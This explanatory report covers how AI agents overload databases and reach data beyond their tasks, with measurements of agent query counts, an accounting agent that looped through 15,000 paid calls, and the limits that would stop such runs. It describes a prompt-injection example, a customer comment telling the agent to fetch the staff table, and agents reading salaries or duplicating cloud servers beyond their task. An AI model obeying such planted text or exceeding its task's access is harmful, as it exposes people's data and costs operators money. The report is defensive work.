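# Database overload and data overreach by AI agents: repeated queries and long-lived permissions

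## How an AI agent reaches a database and what its permissions allow

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Companies now let agents query and change databases, the systems that hold their orders, customer records and accounts. The agent connects with an account or key that somebody set up for it. This access often covers more data than the task needs, or lasts after the task ends. Three harms can follow. Overload happens when requests arrive faster than the database can finish them, so they queue, slow down or fail. Overreach happens when the agent reads or changes data outside its task, or outside the rights of the person it serves, even if its account or key allows this. Propagation happens when a wrong or compromised action spreads from one system to others that trust it.

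Agents commonly reach databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the standard's July version, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Downloads measure use only loosely, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. The announcement also quotes a more direct figure from Honeycomb, a company whose software lets engineers query records of how their systems behave: agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

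### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent why sales fell in March. The agent runs inside a program called the client, which has fetched a list of tools from an MCP server. The list gives each tool's name, description and inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, includes an example tool named `execute_sql`, whose main input is a query in SQL, the usual language for databases. A tool like this lets the model write any query unless the server or the database restricts it.

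The model picks the tool and writes a query, perhaps for total sales by month and region. This is a tool call, a request by the agent that software outside the model carries out. The client passes the call to the server, which connects to the database with a stored credential and sends the query. The database checks the account's rights, finds the rows and returns them. The client adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model produces an answer or another query. If sales fell only in the north, the next query might break the north down by product, and a third might retrieve returns or discounts.

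*Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (Giurgiu and Nidd, 2025) works through a similar case at a logistics company. An agent has to find unusual delivery delays in a database whose table names it does not know. It searches the catalogue for names containing "delivery" or "delay", fetches five rows from a promising table, infers that two columns are timestamps, and averages the difference between them by region. If the averages hardly vary, it drops the hypothesis and may try another table.

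Errors can also lead to repeated queries. Under the MCP specification, clients should pass errors that occur while a tool runs back to the model, so that it can correct its input and retry. This works well for a mistyped date but much less well for an overloaded database, because each retry adds to the load that caused the failure. The specification requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls and recommends that a human be able to refuse a call, but whoever builds the system decides how strictly to apply either safeguard.

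A sales dashboard queries the same database, but a developer wrote its queries in advance, tested how long each one takes and fixed the slow ones. Its load grows with the number of people using it. Nobody has tested an agent's query before it runs. Giurgiu and Nidd point out that databases still plan queries and store results as if all queries were like the dashboard's. They note that a cache that looks up results by the exact text of a query doesn't help when an agent asks the same thing in different words, and that hundreds of agents probing the catalogue at once compete for the same locks. They support this with a worked example, while a group at Berkeley has counted the queries that agents send.

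### What a query uses up

A running query occupies one of a limited number of connections to the database. It uses processor time to filter, sort and add up rows, and it reads from disk any data not already in memory. It also takes locks, which make one operation wait when two could interfere with each other.

Connections are the easiest of these to count. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, typically allows 100 at once by default. Albe (2020), in *Tuning max_connections in PostgreSQL*, adds that three of the 100 are for administrators only, so that they can still get in when other users have filled the rest. Leaving that reserve aside, the ceiling on throughput is a simple division:

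queries per second = connections ÷ seconds per query

At 20 milliseconds a query, 100 connections serve 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 queries a second. At 2 seconds a query they serve 50.

A few slow queries can do more harm than many fast ones. If a shop's website sends 1,000 queries a second at 20 milliseconds each, they keep an average of 20 of its 100 database connections busy. If agents also send 40 queries a second that take two seconds each, they will fill the other 80, and customers at the checkout will start to wait. It would take an extra 4,000 fast queries a second to fill those 80 connections.

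Real capacity is usually lower than this ceiling, because queries running at the same time share processors and disks and slow each other down. Raising the connection limit does not remove that constraint. Postgres Weekly's *The Challenges of Setting max_connections* lists the drawbacks of a high limit, including memory use for each connection, disk contention and more scheduling work for the operating system.

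An agent can also tie up a database between queries by leaving a transaction open. A transaction is a group of statements that succeed or fail together, and it holds its locks until it ends. The MCP specification gives a database transaction as an example of state that a server may keep from one tool call to the next. If the model takes ten seconds to generate its next step, the transaction holds its locks and connection for those ten seconds, and other work may have to wait.

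### What the permissions limit, and what they leave open

A database account is a name with a set of rights, such as permission to read the orders table or to change it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not specify which account an agent gets. It makes authorization optional, and a server that runs as a local process takes its credentials from its environment, where whoever set it up left them. Cockroach Labs' *Why Your AI Agent Has an Identity Problem* (2026) claims that most deployed agents run under a shared service account, a single login for several programs, with rights far wider than any one task needs. The company sells a database with finer controls and offers no survey to support "most". Sharing an account is still a real weakness, because if ten agents use the same one, the log records the account's name but not which agent acted or for whom.

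Services on a network often accept a token, a string that proves its holder may act. Anyone who has the token can usually use it, including someone who stole it. Cockroach Labs recommends keeping tokens in the layer that carries out tool calls, so that they never enter the text the model reads and cannot leak through its output. The model can still use the access a token grants, because that layer attaches the token to every call the model makes.

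The scope of a token or account is the set of actions and data that it permits. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against broad scopes such as `db:*`, because a thief who steals a token with such a scope can immediately reach unrelated data. It recommends starting with a few low-risk rights and adding others as operations require them. Two of the protocol's own rules, however, tend to broaden permissions. When a server does not indicate which scopes a request needs, the client requests every scope the server lists. When a client needs another scope, it should also request its earlier ones again, so permissions accumulate over a long task. Even a narrow scope does not prevent mistakes within it, since an agent with the right to delete orders can delete the wrong ones.

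An access token expires at a set time, but many services also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without going back to the user. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, expects that agents may make such arrangements more common, because their tasks can run for a long time and across several systems. The risk is a long-lived permission, which is access that stays valid after the task it was granted for. A short expiry reduces that risk but does not limit what an agent does before the token expires. In one hour, a single connection can run 180,000 queries of 20 milliseconds each, one after another.

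Read-only access stops an agent from changing data. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction blocks commands that create, drop or empty tables, as well as those that grant permissions. Read-only access does not keep confidential rows from the agent, and a query that only reads can be as slow as any other. PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* describes a setting, off by default, that makes new transactions read-only. An account without write permission is a stronger choice, because an agent that can send any SQL can reverse that setting for its own session.

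Row-level security is a set of database rules that decide, row by row, what each account may see or change. In an example from PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a table of customer accounts has a column for the responsible manager, and the rule allows access to a row only if that column matches the name of the current database user. Tables have no such rules by default. Administrators with full rights always bypass them, and the account that owns the table normally does too. If an agent's MCP server connects under one shared account, the current user is that account regardless of who asked the question, so the rule cannot distinguish between managers unless the server also passes on the person's identity. Row-level security also does not protect the database against overload.

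A query time limit aborts any statement that runs too long. In PostgreSQL it is off by default, and it applies to each statement separately. A two-second limit would therefore stop a ten-minute query, but it would not stop an agent from sending a new query each time one is aborted and keeping its connection busy all day. A session can also change the limit for itself, as it can with the read-only default.

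The last term, prompt injection, is an attack in which someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. In the sales example, a customer might write in a comment field that whoever analyses the record should also fetch the staff table and include it in the answer. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *prompt injection is not sql injection* that language models do not separate data from instructions, and that filters and special training try to impose that separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's view that the weakness may never be completely fixed. Filters and training can make an attack less likely to succeed, but they do not prevent an agent from overreaching by mistake when there is no attacker.

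### The confused deputy

Part of this problem is older than language models and is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program with broad rights that is led to use them for someone with fewer. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the idea with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler the right to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler, which had the right to write there, overwrote the records.

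Hardy saw no fault in the compiler's code. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have solved this, because banning one file leaves the others exposed, while banning the whole directory blocks people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would have needed a capability for the billing file to misdirect the output there, and did not have one.

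An agent with a shared account stands where the compiler stood. The sales manager may have the right to see one region, while the account can read them all, and the query reaches the database under the account's name. Prompt injection lets in someone with even less standing, since the author of a customer comment may have no rights in the company at all. The NCSC accordingly advises builders to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Cockroach Labs sees the same danger where one agent delegates to another and passes on its full rights, and recommends that each hand-over narrow them. (MCP's own security guidance mostly uses the term for something more specific, an attack in which a malicious client exploits a consent that the user gave earlier to an intermediary server.)

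### Overload, overreach and propagation apart

The three harms often occur together, but they have different causes, so a limit that stops one may not stop the others. In the sales example, each harm can occur on its own.

Agents can overload a database even when their permissions are narrow. Suppose the agent can only read the sales tables, and the manager is entitled to see every row. The agent runs a two-second query comparing five years of order lines, finds nothing, changes a condition and tries again. Forty colleagues ask similar questions the same morning. The website slows down for customers, although nobody sees data they shouldn't and no data changes. A cap on the total number of connections the agents can use would have helped here, but tighter permissions would not.

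An agent can overreach with a single fast query. Suppose it tests whether resignations explain the fall, and reads the salaries and sick leave of the northern sales team. The account permits this, the query takes 20 milliseconds, and measures of load show nothing unusual. The harm is done once the agent has read the rows, even if they never appear in its answer. A time limit would not have stopped the query, but an account without access to the staff tables would have.

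An agent's error can spread to other systems even if the agent neither overloads the database nor touches forbidden data. Suppose the manager asks the agent to update the sales forecast, a table it is allowed to change. The agent mistakes delayed orders for cancelled ones and enters a forecast that is far too low. The purchasing system reads that table every night and orders less stock, and a supplier's system then cuts production. Each system acts within its permissions, with no sign that the number it receives is wrong. Row-level security would not stop the change, because the agent is allowed to edit that row. A suitable limit is a check between the systems, such as a rule that holds back any forecast far from last month's until a person approves it.

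## How agents query: the Berkeley measurements

In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how AI agents query databases. They note that a model may write good SQL but lacks information about what a particular company's tables contain. The agent makes up for this by exploring the database and testing possible answers, as the logistics agent did in its search for delivery delays. Liu and colleagues call this "agentic speculation". They expect it to become the main workload of data systems, and they ran two small studies of it.

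### Fifty attempts at one question

The first study tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on BIRD, a public benchmark of questions to turn into SQL. In one setup, several agents attempted a question independently and another agent picked one of their solutions. In the other, a single agent kept sending queries until it settled on an answer. More attempts raised the success rate in both setups, by between 14% and 70%.

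The researchers then looked for repeated work. Before a database runs a query, it builds a plan, which is a tree of operations such as reading a table, filtering its rows, joining it to another table and adding up a column. Queries with different text can share much of their plans. In the sales example, a query for March sales by region and one for March sales by product both read the orders table and keep only the rows for March. Liu and colleagues took the plans from 50 independent attempts by GPT-4o-mini at each question, cut them into pieces of every size and counted how many were distinct. The distinct pieces often made up less than 10% to 20% of the total.

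If 15% of the pieces were distinct and every piece took the same amount of work, a database that ran each distinct piece only once would do 15% of the work. Real pieces differ greatly in how much work they take, so this is only a rough guide. The set-up also favours repetition, because 50 attempts by one model at one question will naturally overlap. It does not show how much work overlaps when different employees' agents ask different questions. *AgentSM* (Biswal, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that. It tested agents on Spider 2.0, a benchmark with large company-style databases, and found that they went through much the same opening steps for different questions about the same database.

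Repeating queries makes sense for an agent. If each attempt had a 30% chance of being right and attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five was right would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The real gain is smaller, because attempts by the same model share some mistakes and something still has to pick out the right answer. But whoever runs the agent pays only for a little more model time, while the extra load affects everyone who uses the database. Looking up a column again is also safer than guessing its name, because a new session normally starts without anything that earlier sessions found. The database does nearly as much work for the fiftieth lookup as for the first, and the repeated lookup produces nothing new.

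*DataClawEval* (2026), however, compared 16 agents on data-engineering tasks and found almost no correlation between an agent's average number of tool calls and its score. Both findings can hold, since a given model may do better with more attempts, while a weaker model may make many calls because it plans badly.

### A dozen queries per task

The second study used harder tasks and a stronger model, OpenAI's o3. Each of the 22 tasks required data from two separate databases, for example customer records in one and those customers' votes in another. The model attempted every task twice, producing 44 traces, or step-by-step records. About half ended in a correct answer. The researchers labelled each action by hand, then repeated the exercise with hints in the prompt, such as which column held the relevant information.

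| Activity, average per trace | Without hints | With hints | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Looking through tables | 3.44 | 2.95 | −14% |
| Examining particular columns | 3.56 | 2.57 | −28% |
| Trying out part of the answer | 4.28 | 2.71 | −37% |
| Trying out the whole answer | 1.26 | 1.05 | −17% |
| Total queries in SQL | 12.67 | 10.38 | −18% |

(The four activities add up to slightly less than the totals, presumably because some queries fitted none of the labels.)

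When the model had no hints, more than half of its queries were exploration, and only about one in ten attempted the whole answer. Exploration mostly came first, but the model kept returning to it, so a database could not treat the first few queries as rough work and the rest as serious. Hints cut the total number of queries by 18.1%. Liu and colleagues' summary gives a reduction of more than 20% "depending on phase", which is true of two of the four activities but not of the total.

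Suppose a company's staff ask 100 questions in ten minutes, and the company runs ten agents in parallel on each question. If every agent sends 12.67 queries, the database receives 12.67 × 10 × 100 = 12,670 queries, about 21 a second. If each query takes two seconds, they would keep 42 of PostgreSQL's default 100 connections busy on average. Hints would reduce the total to 10,380 queries. Running one agent per question would reduce it to 1,267, so the number of parallel agents matters far more here than the hints do. The two-second figure is an assumption, because Liu and colleagues counted queries but did not report how long they took. It is pessimistic for exploratory queries, since fetching five rows usually takes much less time.

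### Current models send about as many

Queries per task have shown no clear trend since then. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, a study led from the same Berkeley group, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models 104 questions, five times each. Every question involved at least two databases, and the researchers had deliberately made most of the data messy. For example, a contract's value might appear as "1.5M" in one row and "one million five hundred thousand dollars" in another.

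| Model | Database queries, average | Database queries, hardest question | All tool calls, full information | All tool calls, no descriptions or hints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 38.5 | 30.3 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 33.4 | 24.9 | 34.2 |

The query counts come from runs in which the agents had descriptions of the tables and hints about the messy data, so the most comparable figure from 2025 is o3's 10.38. The comparison is loose because the tasks, hints and counting methods differ. For Claude and GPT-5.5, Ma and colleagues counted commands, and one command can contain many SQL statements. GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that inspected the tables, queried them and combined the results. Ma and colleagues counted many of these programs as Python runs, so the database may have received considerably more than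 9.2 statements.

*DiagDBench* (2026) includes still newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, in its tests of how well agents diagnose and repair database problems. It allows each agent at most 20 database actions per problem, so it is a useful example of a hard cap but cannot show how many actions the agents would take without one.

There is still an incentive to repeat attempts. GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the three models Ma and colleagues tested, was right 57% of the time on a single attempt. With five attempts per question, no model found a right answer to more than 70% of the questions, but the extra attempts bring a sizeable gain for anyone who can tell which answer is right.

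Averages also don't show bursts of calls. The three models sent calls in parallel on fewer than 10% of their turns, but Gemini sent up to 100 at once, which equals PostgreSQL's default connection limit. Ma and colleagues recommend more parallel calls to shorten the user's wait. The database would then receive the same work in less time, which is worse if it is already near its limit.

The newer study also helps explain which information saves queries. Removing the hints alone changed the number of tool calls by less than 1.5 per attempt, while removing the table descriptions as well added between 3.1 and 9.3. Describing what each table contains therefore seems to save more exploration than warning about bad data. On one dataset of government contracts, the hints increased Claude's calls from 39.4 to 53.5 because they alerted it to corrupted identifiers, which it then worked through row by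 row. Without the hints, it made fewer calls but missed the corruption and returned wrong answers, so a low query count is not a good target in itself.

### A database designed for agents

Liu and colleagues propose a database that handles speculation differently from ordinary queries. Their proposal is only a design, but other groups have since built and tested some of its parts.

SQL specifies which data to return but not what the data is for, so a database must treat an exploratory query and a final calculation alike. In the new design, an agent sends its queries with a "brief", a plain-language note giving its goal, the stage it has reached and how accurate the answer must be. An agent comparing sales on the two American coasts might request figures for any two states on each coast and let the database choose the states. A language model inside the database reads the brief and decides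 which queries to run, in what order and how thoroughly. This adds a second model that can misinterpret the task. Liu and colleagues also leave open how to turn a brief into a required level of accuracy.

During exploration, an approximate answer is often enough. Suppose an agent needs to know what share of orders customers returned, and the orders table has 100 million rows. The database can read rows in random order, updating its estimate and margin of error after each batch. For a share near 10%, the 95% margin after n rows is about 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ n). Reading 10,000 rows, or one in every 10,000, gives a margin of about 0.6 percentage points, which is enough to see whether returns have doubled. Halving the margin takes four times as many rows. Sampling is of little use for finding one faulty invoice, and a rough answer can add work if the agent sends several follow-up queries to refine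 it. *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (2026) applies the method to reduce calls to expensive AI models, so its results do not show how much database work the method would save when agents explore data.

The database would also warn an agent before running a resource-intensive query, and might suggest looking at California instead of the whole country. In *BAP-SQL*, Peng, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use such warnings. Before running a query, the model could request an estimate of the number of rows, the length of the result and the database work required, then run, rewrite or drop the query. A separate program enforced hard limits. Under the two tightest budgets, the model answered 34.5% and 37.2% of questions correctly, compared with 32.6% and 35.2% for a version trained in the same way without estimates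 or rewriting.

The warnings did not reduce the load, however. Total database work was about 0.8% higher than with the model before its final stage of training. That training rewarded correct answers, good evidence and a small number of queries, but it did not reward queries that took less work to run. In this experiment, only the hard limits protected the database, though warnings might still reduce the work if an agent were trained or instructed to do so.

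Of the design's parts, shared work most directly addresses the repetition in the first study. If several requests need the same join, the database would compute it once and keep the result. *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (2026) shows how much time a stored result can save within one agent's session. Agents answered a chain of questions about which authors had written papers together. In two of three SQL sessions with Anthropic's Opus model, the agent stored the pairs of co-authors as a table, and its two later questions took 41 to 95 milliseconds. In the third session, those questions took 4.0 to 4.6 seconds. So newer models can avoid some repetition without a new kind of database, but only if they can create a table, which a read-only transaction does not allow.

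Finally, the database would keep a memory of earlier findings, such as how a column encodes dates or which tables hold sales. This part has the best experimental support. On 75 questions from Spider 2.0, Biswal and colleagues' agents averaged 15.99 steps and 52.0% accuracy when they could read organised notes from earlier exploration, compared with 20.36 steps and 17.3% accuracy when they could not. The form of the notes mattered, as raw logs of earlier sessions brought no improvement in a smaller test.

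A memory can also go out of date. *Grounding Agent Memory*, a Microsoft study (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), tested this with 40 questions about a database whose structure changed without notice halfway through. Without memory, an agent running on GPT-5.4 sent 8.8 queries per question and passed 39% of the questions. With notes that a second agent wrote from the first agent's past sessions, it sent 5.6 and passed 70%. When the second agent could also query the database to check its notes, the first agent sent 4.7 and passed 73%. The 4.7 excludes the second agent's queries, so the total load on the database fell by less than the drop from 8.8 to 4.7 implies, although those queries can run when the database is less busy.

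Liu and colleagues raise another problem that neither test addresses. If agents working for different people share a memory to reduce database overload, one person's agent may receive information that only another person had the right to see.

### Why not give agents a copy?

A simpler solution is to keep agents that are exploring data away from the production database, which serves customers. Companies have long done this with human analysts, whose queries they can send to a replica, a second database that continually receives the first one's changes, or to an analytics database, which they load every night and which suits large calculations. Companies can also replace free SQL with a fixed set of prepared queries in which the agent fills in only details such as the month and region.

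Two recent papers support these options. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) generated more than 20,000 questions with matching SQL for 376 database designs and found that a few hundred templates cover the vast majority of the queries. *A Query Engine for the Agents* (2026) takes separation further with an engine for large collections of text, such as chat logs, that is small enough to run inside the agent's own isolated workspace.

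The objection is a good one for questions that only read data and can tolerate last night's figures. An agent that overloads the analytics copy does not delay customers at the checkout, but it may delay the company's analysts, so the copy needs its own limits. Giurgiu and Nidd add that existing systems suit either a few long analytical queries or many short transactions. Agents send a stream of tiny lookups, each touching different tables, which fits neither pattern well.

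A copy also does not prevent overreach if it includes the salary table. Fixed interfaces limit overreach better, since an agent cannot get data that no prepared query returns, but they handle unexpected questions less well. The templates came from questions generated to fit each database's design, and an agent investigating a fall in sales may need a combination of tables that nobody prepared.

Copies are hardest to use when an agent needs to change the data. To find a crew for a delayed flight, an agent might try several reassignments, each with dozens of updates, and keep only the best. It needs a private version of the data for each attempt and a way to transfer the chosen changes back. There is already demand for this. At Neon, a company that offers PostgreSQL as a cloud service, Liu and colleagues observed that agents created 20 times as many branches (separate versions of a database)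 as humans did and undid changes 50 times as often.

Full copies are slow to create and take up storage. Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026) built *Chronos*, a system that avoids them. Each branch is assigned a range of numbers, and each version of a row is stored with the range in which it is visible. Suppose a price is visible from 0 to 99, and a branch with the range 30 to 39 changes it. Chronos stores the new price for 30 to 39 and keeps the old one for 0 to 29 and 40 to 99. Creating a branch copies no rows, and a later merge makes the chosen changes visible in all the connected databases at once. In a test where an agent explored many alternatives, Chronos was 16.7 times as fast as cloning a PostgreSQL database. Ordinary operations took 1.12 to 1.75 times as long as without it. The computing operations team of CMS, an experiment at the physics laboratory CERN, already uses the system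 to manage agents' knowledge and give them separate workspaces.

Chronos keeps trial changes separate, but every branch runs on the same underlying databases, so a slow query in a private branch can still delay work in the main one. The separation also depends on all queries passing through Chronos's layer, so an agent with a direct credential for the underlying database could bypass it.

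## An accounting agent that kept retrying on a corrupted value

The agents in the Berkeley studies sent many queries, but most of them got closer to an answer. An agent can also send thousands of requests without making progress. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, documents such a case at an unnamed financial-services company.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a company that used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and gave it direct read and write access to internal billing databases. The agent came to a record with a corrupted null value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. Null is a database's marker for a missing value, and software that expects a number or a date often fails when it receives one. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction.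 In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

### Four calls a second

The published figures give a rough rate and price:

15,000 calls ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 4.2 calls a second

$50,000 ÷ 15,000 calls ≈ $3.33 a call

The true rate was somewhat higher, since the run took less than an hour. The price per call assumes that the whole charge came from those calls. That price is high, and a growing history may explain it. If the agent sent a language model its full record of attempts each time, and each failure added 500 words, the hundredth call would contain about 50,000 words. The rate also suggests that the agent made several calls per attempt or worked on several attempts at once. A model that takes five seconds per step completes only 720 steps in an hour, so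 the agent would have made about 21 calls per step.

Four calls a second would not strain most databases. If each paid call came with one query that took 20 milliseconds, the agent would keep less than a tenth of one connection busy on average. If each query took two seconds, the agent would occupy about eight of the 100 connections PostgreSQL allows by default.

Something else probably disrupted the transactions. The agent may have changed a billing record inside a transaction and left the transaction open while it struggled with the formatting tool, so every payment involving that record had to wait for the lock. It may have written wrong or incomplete corrections, which could make payments fail even if the database was running quickly. Its queries may have been very slow, perhaps because each attempt searched the whole ledger for similar records, though each query would have needed to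 take about 24 seconds to fill all 100 connections. The loop may also have used up a limit on calls to an outside service that it shared with the payment software.

Churchill blames the write access. This is plausible if wrong corrections caused the disruption, but the published account does not settle the matter.

### Why an agent keeps trying

Retrying makes sense when the cause of a failure is temporary, such as a dropped connection. The null value was a permanent fault, so the tool would have failed in the same way every time. An error message such as "formatting failed" does little to help a model tell a temporary fault from a permanent one. Some programs don't pass the model even that message. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning program that keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets one it can read, discarding the error after each failed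 attempt.

An agent may also lose track of what it has tried. Models can read only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks many agents replace their earlier history with a summary. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small model. They made two versions of each of 300 shortened histories, one with the record of the latest completed call and one without, and sampled the model's next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

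Keeping the record of earlier calls does not fully prevent loops, which Chen and colleagues define as calls that exactly repeat an earlier one and get the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history and in 57.3% when it had summaries. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, it repeated a call that was still recorded verbatim in its context.

Neither mistake could continue for an hour if the surrounding program had a firm stopping condition. Hou and colleagues looked for programs without one, using a scanner that reads an agent's source code without running it. The scanner traces the paths that lead from a model's or tool's output back to another call, and checks whether a fixed limit covers each path. They scanned 6,549 public projects and confirmed by hand 68 unbounded loops in 47 of them. Of these loops, 17 were retries and 16 were repeated tool calls. One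 of the 68 loops was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a template. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher. The scanner covers only Python programs built with one of eight agent frameworks, and a comparison with other methods found seven loops it had missed. It also leaves out cases where an agent makes no progress for reasons not visible in the code. The study shows that these programs could run without limit, but not that any of them had done so.

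Another 14 of the confirmed loops were conversations between agents with no limit on the number of turns. Suppose one agent repairs ledger entries and another checks them. The checker rejects an entry because a value is missing, the repairer sends back a new version, and the checker rejects that too. No tool fails, and every message is a reasonable reply to the one before, so the exchange can continue until the budget runs out.

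How often agents loop depends heavily on the model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted runs in which an agent made exactly the same call at least three turns in a row. One model did so in 28.9% of samples, far more often than the others. Across six Qwen and Gemini models, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Loops may cause some of those failures by wasting steps, but hard tasks probably lead to both loops and failures.

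### Where each limit would have cut the run

The table applies six kinds of limit to the accounting run, each on its own. It assumes one $3.33 call per attempt and counts from the first failure.

| Limit | Example setting | Paid calls | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 15,000 | $50,000 |
| Cap on steps | 50 steps | 50 | $167 |
| Spending limit | $100, checked before each call | 30 | $100 |
| Detection of identical calls | Stop before the third | 2 | $7 |
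| Detection of similar calls | Stop after ten in a row | 10 | $33 |
| Increasing waits | One second, then doubling | 12 in the first hour | $40 |
| Safe repetition of writes | One key per correction | 15,000 | $50,000 |
| Asking a person | After the first permanent error | 1 | $3 |

A cap on steps is the simplest of these, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 as an example. Most agent frameworks offer one, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave it out, switch it off or put it in the wrong place. A 50-step cap does little if an outer program restarts the agent whenever it fails, since 300 restarts would again allow 15,000 steps. The cap should also count calls, because one step can include many. If the accounting agent made 21 calls per step, 50 steps would have cost about $3,500.

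A spending limit works only if the software that makes the calls checks it before each one. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes a system that does this and also limits the number of calls and the amount and growth of the text sent to the model. Its cost limit blocks further calls once the total has crossed a threshold, so the call that crosses it still goes through. If 20 calls are under way at once and each costs $3.33, the overshoot could reach about $67. Reserving each call's expected cost before sending it would avoid most of the overshoot.

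A budget alert from the cloud provider is no substitute. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), billing data at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can be up to 24 hours late. In May 2026 an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large servers and then repeatedly reapplied its setup template, which duplicated them. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card. (AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.)

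InfoQ recommends alerts on the actions themselves, such as renting a large server, because AWS logs these within minutes. Such alerts would have helped the DN42 operator a great deal but the accounting company less, because its agent would already have spent about $4,200 by the time an alert reached someone five minutes into the run. An automatic block would have stopped the agent sooner.

Detecting repeated calls can stop a loop earliest if the calls look alike. The accounting agent was trying to force a correction, so it may have varied its calls, and a check for identical calls would then have missed the loop. *AgentEHR* (2026), a study of agents that work with patient records, classifies failed runs using two definitions of repetition: five identical calls in a row, or ten in a row to the same tool with inputs more than 95% similar. For a ledger, counting failed attempts on each record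 may be better, even when the calls differ.

Software that detects a loop still has to break it. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. If most of the money in the accounting case went on running the model, blocking its tool calls would have saved little.

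Sending the model a message sometimes works better. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic analyses, software detected repeated calls and instructed the model to finish with a summary. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two continued until they reached the cap on calls.

Another option is to bring in a stronger model. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, a fast model that chooses from a list of possible actions. If Jev was about to take the same action in the same situation for the third time, a language model took over for two actions and then handed back control. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, Jev succeeded 77.6% of the time alone and 88.8% when made to take its next-best action instead of repeating itself. With help from a language model, it succeeded 98.6% of the time, averaged over seven such models, at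 71% less cost than having the language model choose every action.

The method did less well on cooking tasks, where some actions cannot be undone. Success averaged 84.1%, about ten percentage points lower than when the language model was in charge throughout. An agent that cooks or writes to a ledger may already have made a serious mistake by the time it starts to repeat itself.

Training can make loops rarer. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of a loop over the one it had been repeating. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average number of steps fell from 15 to fewer than five. The success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Because some runs still looped, the trained model would need a cap too.

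Lengthening the wait between retries slows a loop but doesn't end it. If the first wait is one second and each later wait is twice as long, the nth retry comes after 2ⁿ − 1 seconds of waiting. The eleventh retry comes after 2,047 seconds and the twelfth after 4,095, so the agent makes 12 attempts in the first hour, including the original. Many systems cap the wait. With a one-minute cap, the agent would make 65 attempts in the hour and spend about $217. Waiting gives an overloaded service time to recover, which is useful when several services are retrying at once, but it doesn't fix a missing value. The software also has to apply the wait to the record or the task, because a wait tied to one exact call resets to one second whenever the agent changes a detail of the call.

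Making writes safe to repeat would not have saved any money here, but it might have protected the ledger. A write is safe to repeat if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the balance to $500" is safe, while "add $200 to the balance" is not. To make additions like this safe, the software can attach a key to each correction, built from the record number and the task. If the database receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result and changes nothing. The software has to build the key because a model might invent a new one for each attempt, and the database would then apply the correction again. A similar check might have prevented the duplicate servers in the DN42 case.

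A key lets only one correction through, but it doesn't check whether that correction is right. Churchill therefore suggests that an accounting agent should only propose corrections, and that a person or a second check should apply them.

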